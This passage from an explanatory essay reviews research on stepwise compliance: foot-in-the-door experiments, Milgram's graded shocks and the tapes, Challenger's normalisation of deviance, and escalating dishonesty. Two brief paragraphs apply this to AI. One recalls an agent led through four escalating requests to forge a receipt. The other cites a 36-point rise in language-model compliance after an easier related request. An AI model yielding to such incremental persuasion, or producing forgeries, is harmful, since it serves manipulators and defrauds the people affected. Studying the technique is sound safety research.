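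Dolinski (2009) found that people ordinarily receive several requests a day and refuse some of them. It is hard to see why signing one petition should shape someone's self-image for two weeks when refusing a dozen requests in between doesn't undo the effect. Dolinski proposes that people grant easy requests without thinking about them, and only ask what kind of person they are when a harder request makes them stop and remember the earlier one.

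### Consistency, involvement and the lost excuse

In Robert Cialdini's explanation, people remember what they did last time and want to act the same way, which requires no change in self-image. Cialdini, Trost and Newsom (1995) measured how much people valued consistency and then asked them to complete a 50-item questionnaire, first asking some of them three quick questions about television. Among people who valued consistency highly, 66% agreed after the quick questions and 50% agreed without them. Among the others, 68% agreed after the quick questions and 71% agreed without them.

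The consistency explanation predicts this pattern, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. With about 50 people in each group, a gap of 16 points in either direction would arise by chance about one time in ten. The difference between the two kinds of people is not statistically significant either. Later research offers some indirect support. Burger and Guadagno (2003), in *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure*, found that people with a clear idea of who they are were more likely to help with a food drive for the homeless if they had first signed a letter on the same subject. This arguably fits consistency better than self-perception, because people with a settled self-image have less need to learn about themselves from one signature.

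Evidence for the wider theory of cognitive dissonance, the idea that people feel discomfort when their actions and beliefs conflict, has also weakened. In a standard experiment, people write an essay against their own opinion. According to the theory, those who feel free to refuse should change their opinion more. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance*, repeated this experiment across many laboratories and did not find the expected difference. Sleegers (2024), in *When replication fails*, cautions that the failure concerns one experimental procedure and doesn't refute the theory. Still, the result makes the theory a less secure explanation of why people grant a second request.

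A simpler possible explanation is that the first request makes people more involved with its topic. Signing a petition about safe driving might make people think about accidents and care more about preventing them. This could explain some of the 76% compliance in the billboard experiment, but not the compliance of the groups whose first request was about the beauty of California. If those people became more involved in anything, it was in good causes generally.

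Granting a small request may also take away an excuse. After signing the petition, a person can no longer truthfully refuse a request by saying "I never do this sort of thing". In the billboard experiment, though, the person making the second request appeared to know nothing about the petition, so people could still have used the excuse without being challenged. Only they would have known it was untrue, which makes this explanation very similar to the one based on a wish for consistency.

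A first request can make people more likely to agree to a second even when they can't fulfil the first. In an experiment by Dolinski, a man asked passers-by the way to a street that did not exist, and they could only say that they didn't know. A little further on, a woman asked them to watch a heavy bag for a few minutes. Among those the man had stopped, 58% agreed, compared with 34% of those he had not. Failing to give directions seems unlikely to have made many people see themselves as unusually helpful. They may have felt that they owed the next person some help, but a desire to be consistent would predict the same result, since they had already tried to help once.

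### When the effect disappears or reverses

According to Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon, the foot-in-the-door technique works only when the requests benefit other people or society, and paying people to comply with the first request weakens it. The length of the delay between requests made no difference on average. Other meta-analyses found that the technique can work whether one person makes both requests or two different people do.

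Despite those averages, a small first request can make people less likely to agree to a larger one. *When Manipulation Backfires* (Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger, 1999) varied whether the second request came immediately or two days later, and whether it came from the same person or someone new. When the same person made the larger request immediately, people agreed less often than those who had received only the larger request. In the other three combinations, they agreed more often. People in the first group may have felt that they had already done their share, or resented what now looked like a trick. An analysis that considers delay and requester separately can miss this reversal, because neither causes it alone.

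A small request can increase compliance with a larger one even when both come from the same source with no delay. *Fund-Raising on the Web* (2001) reports an experiment in which researchers invited 1,008 people to visit a charity fundraising website. Those who saw a petition before the appeal for money were more likely to comply with the appeal. People can leave a web page more easily than a conversation, which might reduce their resentment of the second request. But Peter Reingen (1978) found a similar increase face to face, when students answered a short survey about a heart charity before hearing its appeal for donations.

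A small public act can also satisfy people's wish to help or to look helpful, which leaves them less reason to do more. Researchers call this slacktivism. *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* compares it with the foot-in-the-door prediction for acts such as wearing a ribbon to support blood donation. Earlier experiments on blood donation had given inconsistent results.

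### From two polite requests to a series of harmful ones

Gilbert (1981) interpreted Milgram's experiment as the foot-in-the-door technique repeated many times. Suppose a human bookkeeper, instead of an agent, received the four requests that ended in a forged receipt. One employee makes all four in a single session, and Chartrand and colleagues found that compliance fell in that situation. Self-perception should have little effect, because the bookkeeper is paid to grant requests and so has an outside reason for every yes.

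Even if the bookkeeper did draw a conclusion from the early requests, it could make later compliance more or less likely. The new self-image that Freedman and Fraser describe includes being someone "who agrees to requests made by strangers" and someone who acts on their beliefs. A bookkeeper who concludes from correcting a date that they do what colleagues ask will find the backdating easier, while one who concludes that they keep accurate records will find it harder. When every request is for a good cause, both conclusions favour saying yes, so the classic experiments can't show which matters more.

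These experiments also provide little evidence about gradual steps. If people go along because each request is only slightly larger than the last, they should be more likely to agree to the second request when the first is closer to it in size. The meta-analyses found no consistent relation between that gap in size and compliance, although nearly all the first requests in these experiments were easy.

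Dolinski describes an experiment by Guéguen and colleagues (2013) that comes closest to testing a series of requests. A woman stopped men in the street and asked them to take home a 45-question survey. Of those asked with no questions beforehand, 30% agreed. Agreement rose to 60% among men who first answered eight questions chosen so that most people would say no, and to 83% when the eight questions were chosen so that most would say yes. Saying yes repeatedly seems to increase agreement beyond the effect of answering questions, but the questions were about odd jobs around the house and did not become more demanding, let alone more harmful.

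The results for language models don't consistently match the human ones either. In *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025) reproduced the pattern of the soap experiment with simulated people only after adding components for emotion and self-image. Yet the 36-point rise that Meincke and colleagues found after an easier related request is about twice what a correlation of 0.17 would produce from the same starting rate.

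A small effect at each step could still matter over a long series. Suppose someone faces ten requests and has a 10% chance of refusing each. They will grant all ten about 35% of the time. If each yes cuts the chance of refusing the next request by a fifth, that rises to about 63%. The one-fifth reduction is hypothetical and can't be taken from the foot-in-the-door literature, because an experiment with two requests measures the effect of only one yes. In a harmful series, each request is also worse than the last, which gives people a growing reason to refuse.

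## The graded shocks in Milgram's experiments

Most foot-in-the-door experiments use only two requests, both usually for a good cause. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which ran from August 1961 to May 1962, used up to 30 requests, each to hurt a stranger slightly more than the last. They are the most famous example of stepwise compliance in people, but Milgram designed them to study authority, and it is hard to tell whether the small steps contributed to obedience.

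### The procedure

Volunteers answered an advertisement for a study of memory at Yale University. Each met an experimenter and an actor posing as a second volunteer, and a rigged draw made the real volunteer the "teacher" and the actor the "learner". The experimenter attached electrodes to the learner in the next room and sat the teacher in front of a shock generator. *Shock Treatment* (Haslam, Reicher and Millard, 2015) describes a machine with 30 switches, which went up in steps of 15 volts from 15 volts ("slight shock") to 450 volts ("XXX"). The learner never received a shock, but the teacher did not know that.

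The teacher tested the learner's memory for word pairs and pressed the next switch after every wrong answer. In most versions the learner followed a script of protests. In Macmillan's account, he grunted at the third, fourth and fifth switches, and at 120 volts he complained of the pain. At 150 volts he demanded to be let out. At 330 volts he screamed and then, according to Psych Web, fell silent. The experimenter told teachers to treat silence as a wrong answer, so the shocks continued.

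If a teacher hesitated, the experimenter had four fixed prods to use in order. The first was a polite request to continue. In the second, the experimenter said that the experiment required the teacher to continue, and in the third, that continuing was essential. The fourth was "You have no other choice, you must go on". If the teacher still refused, the session ended.

Milgram also asked people how far they thought they would go. Most expected to go no further than 135 volts, and psychiatrists predicted that about one person in a thousand would reach 450. In the first version of the experiment, 26 of 40 people reached 450 volts.

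### What varied and what stayed the same

Milgram ran 23 versions, with 20 or 40 people in each. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled 21 of them and found that 323 of 740 people, or 44%, went to the top. They left out two versions in which going on to 450 volts meant defying the experimenter. These are some of the results:

| Version | Reached 450 volts | Share |
|---|---|---|
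| Another teacher pressed the switches | 37 of 40 | 93% |
| Learner did not cry out | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Learner protested from the next room (baseline) | 25 of 40 | 63% |
| Learner sat in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Teacher held the learner's hand to a shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Experimenter left and gave a phone number | 9 of 40 | 23% |
| Two experimenters gave conflicting directions | 4 of 20 | 20% |
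| Three teachers proposed levels and the lowest counted | 7 of 40 | 18% |
| Learner was a friend or relative | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Two fellow teachers refused to go on | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Teacher chose every level, without orders | 1 of 40 | 3% |

Features of the experimenter and features of the learner predicted obedience about equally well. This fits what Dariusz Dolinski and Tomasz Grzyb told Medical Xpress (2024), that the teacher faces two unpleasant options, one involving the experimenter and the other the learner, and neither is clearly better.

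The generator had the same 30 switches in every version of the experiment, so the small steps can't explain why obedience was 93% in one version and 10% in another. The steps could still have raised obedience in all the versions where the experimenter ordered each increase, but comparing those versions with each other can't show whether they did. Testing this would require a version that kept the orders but removed the graded steps, and Milgram never ran one.

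### Gilbert's argument

Gilbert gives two reasons why the grading matters. First, the initial shock is so mild that it does little more than signal a mistake to the learner. Refusing to give it would seem absurd, so the teacher begins to comply. Second, there is no obvious point at which to stop after that. Someone who has just given 285 volts and wants to refuse 300 has to explain why 15 more volts make the difference, and any good reason for refusing now is probably also a reason to have refused earlier.

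This makes stopping awkward as well as hard to justify. An essay in The Psychologist lists four features of the procedure that made refusal hard: small increments, a lack of responsibility, an unfamiliar situation and little time to act. These features could reinforce each other. A teacher with an hour to think might notice that 300 volts is dangerous however small the last step was, but the procedure moved straight on to the next question.

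The version in which teachers chose the shock level themselves seems to be strong evidence against Gilbert's account. They used the same machine, and only one of 40 reached 450 volts. If giving a mild shock in itself led people to give stronger ones, more of these teachers should have raised the level. But nobody ordered or asked them to raise it, and Gilbert could reply that foot-in-the-door effects come from granting requests.

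The version with three teachers comes closer to answering that reply. Two of them were actors, who spoke first and always proposed a higher level. The real volunteer then proposed a level, and the shock was set at the lowest of the three proposals. The actors therefore kept suggesting that the volunteer go slightly further, but the experimenter gave no orders, and the volunteer could stop the increase without the others' agreement. Seven of 40 volunteers went to the top level, far fewer than the 25 who did so under orders. One did so without any suggestions, but with groups this small, the difference between one and seven could be due to chance.

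When Haslam, Loughnan and Perry analysed all the versions together, the absence of orders to increase the shock was the strongest predictor of disobedience. Only 12% of people without these orders gave the maximum shock, compared with 49% of the rest. So a graded series of shocks is not enough on its own to produce high obedience. It might still be necessary, or it might make orders more effective.

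### Where people stopped

*Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Packer, 2008) pooled eight of Milgram's experiments and found that in each, people were most likely to stop at 150 volts, when the learner first asked to be released. More people stopped at 150 volts in the experiments with less obedience overall, and no other voltage had this relationship. People did not become more likely to stop as the learner's cries of pain grew worse.

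The step to 150 volts was the same size as every other step on the machine, but it became a breakpoint because the learner withdrew his consent at that point. Something outside the series can therefore create a breakpoint even when the steps are small. Packer's result also supports part of Gilbert's argument, since people tended to carry on while the situation got gradually worse and stopped when it changed in kind.

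Few of those who passed 150 volts stopped later. Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, reports that in Milgram's Experiment 5, 79% of them continued to the end. Since 26 of the 40 people in that experiment reached 450 volts, 33 must have passed 150 and seven must have stopped by then. Over the next 20 switches, only seven more people stopped. If their chance of stopping was the same at every switch, it was

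$$1 - \left(\frac{26}{33}\right)^{1/20} \approx 0.012$$

or about 1.2% per switch. The corresponding average for the first ten switches is just under 2%. With seven people stopping in each part, the difference between those rates means little. What is remarkable is that the rate did not rise, although the learner spent part of the second stretch screaming and the rest in an alarming silence.

Selection could explain the low stopping rate after 150 volts even if going past that point did not make people more willing to continue. Suppose everyone arrives with a fixed limit that nothing in the session changes. Seven people will not continue once the learner asks to be released, so they stop by 150 volts. Another seven will tolerate that but not the screams or the silence, so they stop later. The other 26 will press every switch, which gives the same results as Experiment 5. The later stopping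 rate is low because the people with the lowest limits have already gone.

The version in which the learner did not cry out fits this explanation quite well. According to The Open University, all 40 people in Milgram's first study went to 300 volts, where the learner pounded on the wall, so the voltage labels alone had not stopped anyone in 20 switches. Yet 14 people refused before the end, the same number as in Experiment 5. The spoken protests seem to have affected when people refused more than how many did, as if about a third of the volunteers were prepared to refuse and waiting for a reason. With 40 people in each version, though, the matching totals could be a coincidence.

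To make a new experiment ethically acceptable, Burger ran a version of Milgram's Experiment 5 with seventy adults and stopped it at 150 volts, so that nobody had to give what they believed were the most dangerous shocks. Slightly fewer people were willing to continue past that point than in Milgram's experiment. Predicting how many of them would have reached 450 volts doesn't require knowing whether complying made people more willing to continue or the less obedient had already quit.

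### Asking for a severe shock first

Separating those explanations requires a test in which the experimenter starts with a severe shock, such as 150 volts, instead of working up to it. Gilbert asked what would happen in such a test.

Dolinski and Grzyb (2016) made this comparison in *One Serious Shock Versus Gradated Series of Shocks*, and returned to it in a book chapter. If Gilbert was right, fewer people should agree to give 150 volts when it is the first shock. The experiment evidently did not show this. Grzyb and Doliński (2017), in *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, cite it when they write that the foot-in-the-door interpretation of Milgram "has not been demonstrated empirically yet". Grzyb and Dolinski (2020), in *Multiple Feet-in-the-Door and Obedience*, tested the hypothesis in two more studies, which do not seem to have supported it either.

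People may need very little preparation to go as far as 150 volts. In the 2017 experiment, 35 of 40 Polish adults pressed all ten switches, and those who finished needed only about four prompts each from the experimenter. Half of the participants expected to swap places with the learner afterwards, which gave them a selfish reason to be gentle, but this expectation made no measurable difference.

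These results are evidence against the claim that starting with harmless shocks makes people willing to give a fairly severe one. They are weaker evidence about the shocks above that level. For ethical reasons, the modern experiments stop at 150 volts, a third of Milgram's 450-volt maximum, and most of his teachers had not yet refused by that point either. In later Polish work, the researchers also removed the learner's final demand to be let out. Small steps could still help people continue past that demand, or go from 300 volts to 450, but an experiment that stops at 150 volts would not detect this.

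Someone who gets the cold request at 150 volts has also not heard the learner react to nine earlier shocks. Skipping the small steps might make that person less willing to press the switch, but not having heard the grunts and cries might make them more willing, so the two effects could cancel out. A better comparison would play the same recorded reactions to everyone and vary only who had pressed the earlier switches, although watching someone else press them might also affect willingness.

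People can obey at high rates without a long series of small steps. In *On the dynamics of disobedience*, Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2017) had an experimenter tell students in Palermo about a study of sensory deprivation that had caused anxiety, depression and hallucinations. His single unethical request was that they write an enthusiastic message recruiting other students for a longer version, without mentioning the dangers. Of 100 students, 79 wrote it. In a separate group who only read about the situation, 86% said they would refuse. The harm was more remote than an electric shock and would have affected people the students had not met, so the 79% isn't comparable with Milgram's 65%.

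### What makes refusal easier

Among the versions of Milgram's experiment in which the orders continued, obedience fell most when other people refused. In one version, two actors posing as fellow teachers defied the experimenter, who then urged the real volunteer to carry on. Only four of 40 volunteers reached 450 volts. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo found a similarly large effect. Refusal rose from 21% to 76% when two other apparent participants objected to the request and refused to write the message.

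The rebels probably have to be present to influence others. When the experimenter only told students that some others had refused, 26% refused, which is not reliably more than 21%. Even presence may not be enough, because in Burger's experiment people who saw one person refuse obeyed as often as those who saw nobody refuse. The two Palermo rebels stayed beside the student and repeated their objections, so the student would have had to write the message in front of people who had just condemned it. One student said afterwards that they would have written it if the two women had not objected. Conformity to a new majority could explain that student's refusal better than a change in moral judgment.

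In a graded series of shocks, two colleagues who refuse to go on give the teacher a point at which to stop. Their refusal distinguishes this switch from the last one, so the teacher no longer has to explain the difference.

People's own earlier refusals can have a similar effect. In another Palermo condition, a professor first asked students to help frame a colleague by testifying falsely that she had defamed him. Almost everyone refused. A different man then asked them to write the misleading recruitment message, and 42% refused, twice the share among students who received only that request. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo excluded five people who had agreed to the professor's request, but this can't account for the increase. If all five had been included and had written the message, 42 of 105 people, or 40%, would still have refused.

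This looks like stepwise compliance in reverse, in which one refusal leads to another. Students may have wanted to be consistent or, more simply, the professor's outrageous request may have put them on their guard. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo also told students that if they wrote the message, they would have to attend a series of long meetings. Refusal rose to 59%. One student considered the research valuable and refused only because of the meetings, so a refusal is not always evidence of a moral objection.

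### Why people obeyed

Milgram's own explanation was that people under authority enter an agentic state, in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes and stop feeling responsible for what they do. If so, the size of the steps should matter little. A person who gave up responsibility at the first switch has little reason to take it back at the twentieth, and might have given a severe shock just as readily without the smaller ones first.

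According to The Psychologist, Burger's later analysis of the replication found that people's sense of responsibility was related to whether they continued, but expressing concern for the learner was not. Participants who voiced concern needed more prompting but were just as likely to press the 150-volt switch. Yet when Milgram asked his participants afterwards to divide the responsibility, the fully obedient assigned only slightly more to the experimenter than to themselves. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) defend the agentic state by pointing out that people may have judged themselves differently once the session was over.

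In their own experiment, they tried to increase responsibility by having participants teach the learner the material before testing him. Nine of the 40 participants who taught him refused to press all ten switches, compared with four of the 40 who only tested him. The difference was not statistically significant, but the experimenter had to prompt participants more often if they had taught the learner.

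Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher have proposed a rival theory, engaged followership. In their view, people continued because they identified with the experimenter and believed in the scientific purpose of the study, and they stopped when they identified more with the learner. Their best evidence is that people nearly always refused after the fourth prod, the only one that was clearly an order. The order was also the least effective prod when researchers gave each prod to a different group, which suggests that it didn't fail just because people had already resisted the other three.

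Grzyb and Dolinski reply that a polite request from a professor can feel like an order. They also argue that telling people they had no choice broke an earlier promise that they could leave at any time. Both points are reasonable, but they make the agentic state difficult to test. If polite requests count as commands, and explicit commands fail because they break a promise, almost any response to the prods is compatible with the agentic state.

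The evidence for engaged followership also has weaknesses. Haslam, Reicher and Millard restaged five versions of the experiment with 14 professional actors, who played characters they had developed and did not know what the study would involve. Characters who identified more with the experimenter than with the learner gave stronger shocks, but 14 performances are weak evidence about ordinary volunteers. In an earlier study, social psychologists read descriptions of Milgram's versions and estimated whom participants would identify with. Grzyb and Dolinski point out that the psychologists expected participants in Experiment 5 to identify more with the learner than with the experimenter, even though most of those participants obeyed. Obedience was also just as high in a recent experiment that presented the memory task as commercial market research, which is hard to explain if people obeyed out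 of devotion to science.

People may also have kept going because they dreaded a scene. To stop, a teacher usually had to defy the experimenter face to face, and Milgram noted that people feared seeming arrogant or rude. In the versions where teachers could stop without a confrontation, an average of 11% gave the highest shock, compared with 55% in the versions where they couldn't. Some of that gap may be due to orders, because a teacher who is free to choose the shock level isn't being ordered to raise it and can also stop raising it without an argument. Still, fear of confrontation fits with Gilbert's small steps. The embarrassment of walking out is about the same at every switch, while the extra harm from one more switch always looks small, so there may never be a moment when stopping seems worth the embarrassment.

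### What the recordings add

All of these explanations are now less secure, because the original records show that the sessions did not follow the published procedure closely. Tape recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond the four prods. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (Lönnqvist, 2026) summarises archival research which found that Milgram adjusted the procedure to obtain high compliance and edited the famous film of the experiments to play down resistance. After the sessions, interviewers pressed participants to describe what they had done as obedience.

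Many participants also doubted that the shocks were real. PsyPost (2019) describes an analysis of 91 conversations recorded immediately after the sessions, in which most of the obedient participants justified continuing by saying they believed the learner was not really being harmed. Some of them may have been making excuses. If they did believe it, their behaviour is much less disturbing, and their belief suggests another reason why few people stopped late in the series. Each time the learner screamed and the experimenter stayed calm, the teacher had a little more evidence that the experimenter knew something reassuring. Participants could then have become easier to persuade as the shocks increased, even if they had no desire to be consistent with their earlier actions.

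*Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) reports that David Kaposi and David Sumeghy studied 136 complete recordings, from four versions close to the baseline, to see whether obedient teachers did what the experimenter had asked. Each shock was supposed to be part of a five-step sequence: read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. None of the people who went to 450 volts followed the sequence throughout. On average, they broke it in 48.4% of their turns, while people who eventually refused broke it in 30.6% of the turns before they refused.

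The most common breach among obedient teachers was to read the next question while the learner was still screaming. The learner could not have heard it, so he was bound to get it wrong and receive another shock. This is a problem for engaged followership, because someone who cared about the memory study would presumably have wanted the learner to hear the questions. Kaposi and Sumeghy conclude that the scientific setting had collapsed, and that the experimenter's silence about the breaches may have been a form of coercion.

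Much of the gap between 48.4% and 30.6% could arise because obedient people spent longer in the part of the session when breaches were common. Breaches were rare while the learner was quiet, became much more common as his protests intensified, and stayed common after he fell silent. If everyone broke the sequence in 20% of the first ten turns and 60% of the turns after that, someone who gave all 30 shocks would average 47%, and someone who quit after 15 would average 33%.

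The tapes show that the teachers' conduct deteriorated in a way that no one had ordered. The experimenter told them to raise the voltage, but he never told them to talk over the learner or skip the correct answers. They began doing so as the sessions became more distressing, and he rarely corrected them. Most of those who stayed to the end never went back to the proper procedure. The tapes don't show whether people rushed through the questions from stress, from forgetfulness or to avoid hearing the screams.

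## How organisations drift into wrongdoing

Milgram's experimenter ordered each increase in voltage, but people can also move step by step into serious wrongdoing without such orders. In organisations this can take years, and each decision may look reasonable to the people who make it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called one version of this drift the normalisation of deviance. She developed the idea by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard.

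### The seals on Challenger's boosters

The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings, one primary and one backup, sealed each joint against the hot gas inside. The designers did not expect the gas to damage either ring. In November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, gas eroded a primary ring. "The first time it happened, they accepted it," Vaughan says in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*. Engineers ran tests, thought they knew what had happened, and saw no problem on the next launch.

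When the erosion came back a few launches later, engineers compared it with the damage they had accepted before and with tests showing that a ring could lose more material and still seal. In January 1985, after the coldest launch up to then, they found that soot had got past a primary ring, but the backup had held. That April, a primary ring failed to seal and gas damaged the backup. NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for one flight after another.

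Vaughan found the same cycle each time. Engineers saw a sign of danger, officials formally acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Whatever they accepted in one cycle became the standard for the next. Suppose engineers accept any erosion that exceeds the worst they have accepted so far by no more than a small margin $d$. If they begin by tolerating an amount $b_0$, then after $n$ cycles they may tolerate as much as

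$$b_n = b_0 + nd$$

and the rule sets no upper limit. An engineer who compared every ring with the original design would have objected in 1981.

Each safe return also made the risk seem more acceptable, as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains. A safe return is only weak evidence of safety. Challenger's last launch followed 24 successful shuttle missions. If the chance of disaster on each flight had been 1 in 100, the probability of 24 successes in a row would have been $0.99^{24}$, or about 0.79. If the chance had been 1 in 25, the probability would still have been about 0.38. The flight record therefore favoured the safer figure by only about two to one, and all those launches took place in warmer weather.

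The "deviance" Vaughan described was a departure from the standard NASA had started with, which insiders had stopped using. After going through the documents, Vaughan concluded that managers and engineers had followed NASA's rules and believed the shuttle was safe to fly. Even the waivers were an authorised procedure. This differs from the conventional story, recounted in Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, that managers under pressure gambled with the crew's lives. "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'", Vaughan writes in a passage that Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes.

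The final decision fits the gradual pattern less well. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, argued against flying because the forecast was far colder than for any earlier launch. They recognised the cold as a breakpoint but did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers that flying was unsafe. Years of accepted erosion seem to have shifted the burden of proof, so that engineers had to show that the joint would fail instead of someone having to show that it would hold.

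### How a practice outlasts the person who started it

Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand (2003) set out to explain how honest people come to take part in corruption. *Trusted to Deceive* (Jenkins and Delbridge, 2017) summarises the three parts of their model. Institutionalisation turns a corrupt practice into a routine that people carry out with little thought. Rationalisation gives them shared ways to justify the practice to themselves. Socialisation teaches newcomers to perform and accept it.

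In University of Arkansas' *Business As Usual*, Anand describes a large American pharmacy company that billed Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. Medicare was wrongly rejecting about 10% of claims and not correcting its errors, so a company official decided to submit every tenth claim twice. The official eventually left, but the instruction remained part of the routine, and data-entry staff kept duplicating claims without knowing why.

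The official's excuse was that the company took no more than Medicare owed it, and the totals nearly support this. Medicare pays 90 of every 100 claims. If it also pays nine of the ten duplicates, the company collects 99 payments for 100 claims. But staff duplicate every tenth claim whether or not Medicare has rejected it, so on average nine of the ten duplicates are false claims for money that Medicare pays on the originals.

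Socialisation requires a group. Anand describes how veterans befriend newcomers, praise them for being "aggressive" or "loyal" when they go along, and encourage them to see their own misgivings as naive. Those who hold out face disparaging remarks and eventually ostracism. The staff's ignorance at the pharmacy company also required a group, because it depended on splitting the work so that nobody saw all of it. One person acting alone can still turn a dishonest act into a habit and invent excuses, though Anand argues that an excuse works in an organisation only if the group accepts it.

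Ashforth and Anand hold that corruption lasts only when all three processes are present, since without socialisation it would end when its instigators left. The pharmacy company does not fit this account well, because its data-entry staff did not have to adopt corrupt values or accept an excuse. Someone told them to duplicate every tenth entry, and they assumed that was how the job was done.

Jenkins and Delbridge applied the model to a firm they call VoiceTel, whose receptionists answered calls for other businesses and hid the fact that they were not in the client's office. They interviewed 66 staff, including 48 receptionists, 30 of whom talked about lying as part of the job. Receptionists described overcoming an initial discomfort, justifying the lies as good customer service that harmed nobody, and coming to enjoy lying well. The owners had built the deception into the business from the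 beginning, so the company's standards had not slipped. Only the newcomers had changed, and the evidence for this is their own recollections, because the researchers did not follow anyone over time.

### Standards, feelings and excuses

Accounts of gradual wrongdoing often treat as one process three that can happen separately. Suppose a bookkeeper backdates one invoice in January and ten in June. The bookkeeper may have started judging each month by the one before, so that June looks normal. Or the bookkeeper may know that June was wrong but no longer feel the guilt that came with the first invoice. Or the bookkeeper may feel as guilty as ever but have found plenty of reasons over the six months to set the guilt aside.

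| Process | How the bookkeeper might describe June | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| The standard shifts | "It was an ordinary month" | Comparing June with the written rules instead of with May |
| Feeling dulls | "I know it's wrong, but it no longer bothers me" | A reminder of who gets hurt |
| Excuses accumulate | "It's wrong in general, but these clients always pay in the end" | Having to give the excuse to an outsider |

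Vaughan describes Challenger as almost entirely a case of a shifting standard. People who believe they are acting properly have no guilt that could fade and nothing to excuse. Laboratory experiments have studied shifting standards, fading guilt and excuse-making, though usually one at a time.

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, tested whether people overlook a gradual decline in someone else's honesty. In the main part of the experiment, 76 people saw 16 photographs of a jar holding about $10 in pennies, each with an estimate of the amount. To approve an estimate, they signed a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%, and they earned 4% of every estimate they approved. A computer checked one approval in ten and fined them $5 if the estimate was too far off.

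For half the participants, the estimates stayed accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the others, they rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached the same figure. The gradual estimates passed the 10% limit in the fourth round, but nothing alerted participants to this. Over the last six rounds, which were the same for everyone, people approved 52% of the estimates after the gradual rise and 24% after the jump.

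In a second experiment, 74 people judged estimates for 12 rounds, then made their own and were paid for accuracy. Those who had seen the gradual rise guessed $11.14 on average, compared with $10.23 for the others. This suggests that the rise had changed what people believed was in the jar, but not by enough to make their approvals honest, since someone who thought the jar held $11.14 could not honestly approve an estimate above about $12.25.

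These results now deserve little weight. The Atlantic reports that an internal Harvard investigation found that Gino had committed research misconduct in four other papers, which Gino denies. On *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, a Many Co-Authors web page about who handled the 2009 paper's data, Bazerman reports that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies. Bazerman never had the raw data and lacks what is needed to reproduce the results. No outside audit of the results seems to exist. A direct replication of one representative study, in which Bazerman took part, did not confirm the original result. In February 2025, Bazerman wrote of no longer standing by the paper's claims.

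The paper also contains a statistical error. It reports a chi-squared value of 24.10 from 200 observations for the second experiment, but 74 people judging two rounds each make only 148 observations. Treating the two approval percentages as counts out of 100 gives exactly 24.10. The correct counts give about 17.9, which still indicates a large difference between the groups, and a mistake of this kind is not evidence of misconduct.

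Neil Garrett and colleagues (2016) studied whether people's emotional response to their own dishonesty weakens with repetition. Fifty-five people advised a partner, who was secretly working with the researchers, on how much money a jar of pennies held. Exaggerating could earn the adviser money at the partner's expense, earn money for both, or earn the partner money at the adviser's expense. The researchers estimated each person's honest guesses from separate trials that rewarded only accuracy. People exaggerated by about £7 on average when it helped them and hurt the partner, by about £13 when it helped both, and hardly at all when it cost them money. Over 60 trials, the exaggeration grew only when the adviser stood to gain.

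Garrett and colleagues ran a follow-up with 25 people in which some lies helped the partner and cost the adviser nothing, because people who aren't already lying may have no lie to enlarge. People told these lies, but the lies did not reliably grow. This counts against boredom or tiredness as the reason self-serving lies grew, since either should have affected both kinds of lie.

Twenty-five of the participants in the first experiment did the task in a brain scanner. The researchers looked at a region made up mostly of the amygdala, which responds to emotional events. This region responded less to a lie of a given size later in the series than earlier. The more the response fell from one lie to the next, the more the following lie tended to grow.

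The brain evidence is weaker than the behavioural evidence. The test for a falling amygdala response gave a p-value of 0.027, which is modest support from only 25 people, and the amygdala responds to many things besides discomfort about lying. The experiment also had no group that began with a large lie, so it can't establish that the small lies caused the larger ones. Participants may instead have been finding out how far they could go.

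Dishonesty has not always grown in this way in other tasks. In the first experiment of *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, which used repeated die rolls, it tended, if anything, to decline over time. The researchers suggest the payment method may explain the difference. Garrett and colleagues paid for one trial chosen at random, whereas the die-roll study paid for every correct trial, so its participants may have got used to the money as well as to lying.

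In *The Slippery Slope* (2015), Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues studied excuses, which psychologists include under moral disengagement. One researcher's business school, UNC Kenan-Flagler, gives "No one got hurt" and "Everyone does it" as examples. Participants worked through three rounds of problems, and cheating paid 25 cents a problem in the first round and $2.50 in the last. According to the researchers' summary, quoted by Big Think, half the participants cheated in the first round and 60% in the last, compared with only about 30% of a second group who had no chance to cheat until the last round.

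This is the best experimental evidence that small wrongs lead to larger ones, because the researchers compared the same final temptation with and without earlier opportunities to cheat. But the difference between the groups may have other causes. Those without earlier opportunities had just completed two rounds honestly, only because they had no choice, and this may have made honesty seem normal. The others had been able to learn that nobody punished cheating, which would make a calculating person bolder even without any excuses.

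The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* reports that researchers prevented the cheating in one of the experiments by having people think about risks and bad outcomes just beforehand. Thinking about consequences might make excuses harder to believe, but it would also remind people that they could still get caught, so the result fits both explanations.

### When people go straight to the large bribe

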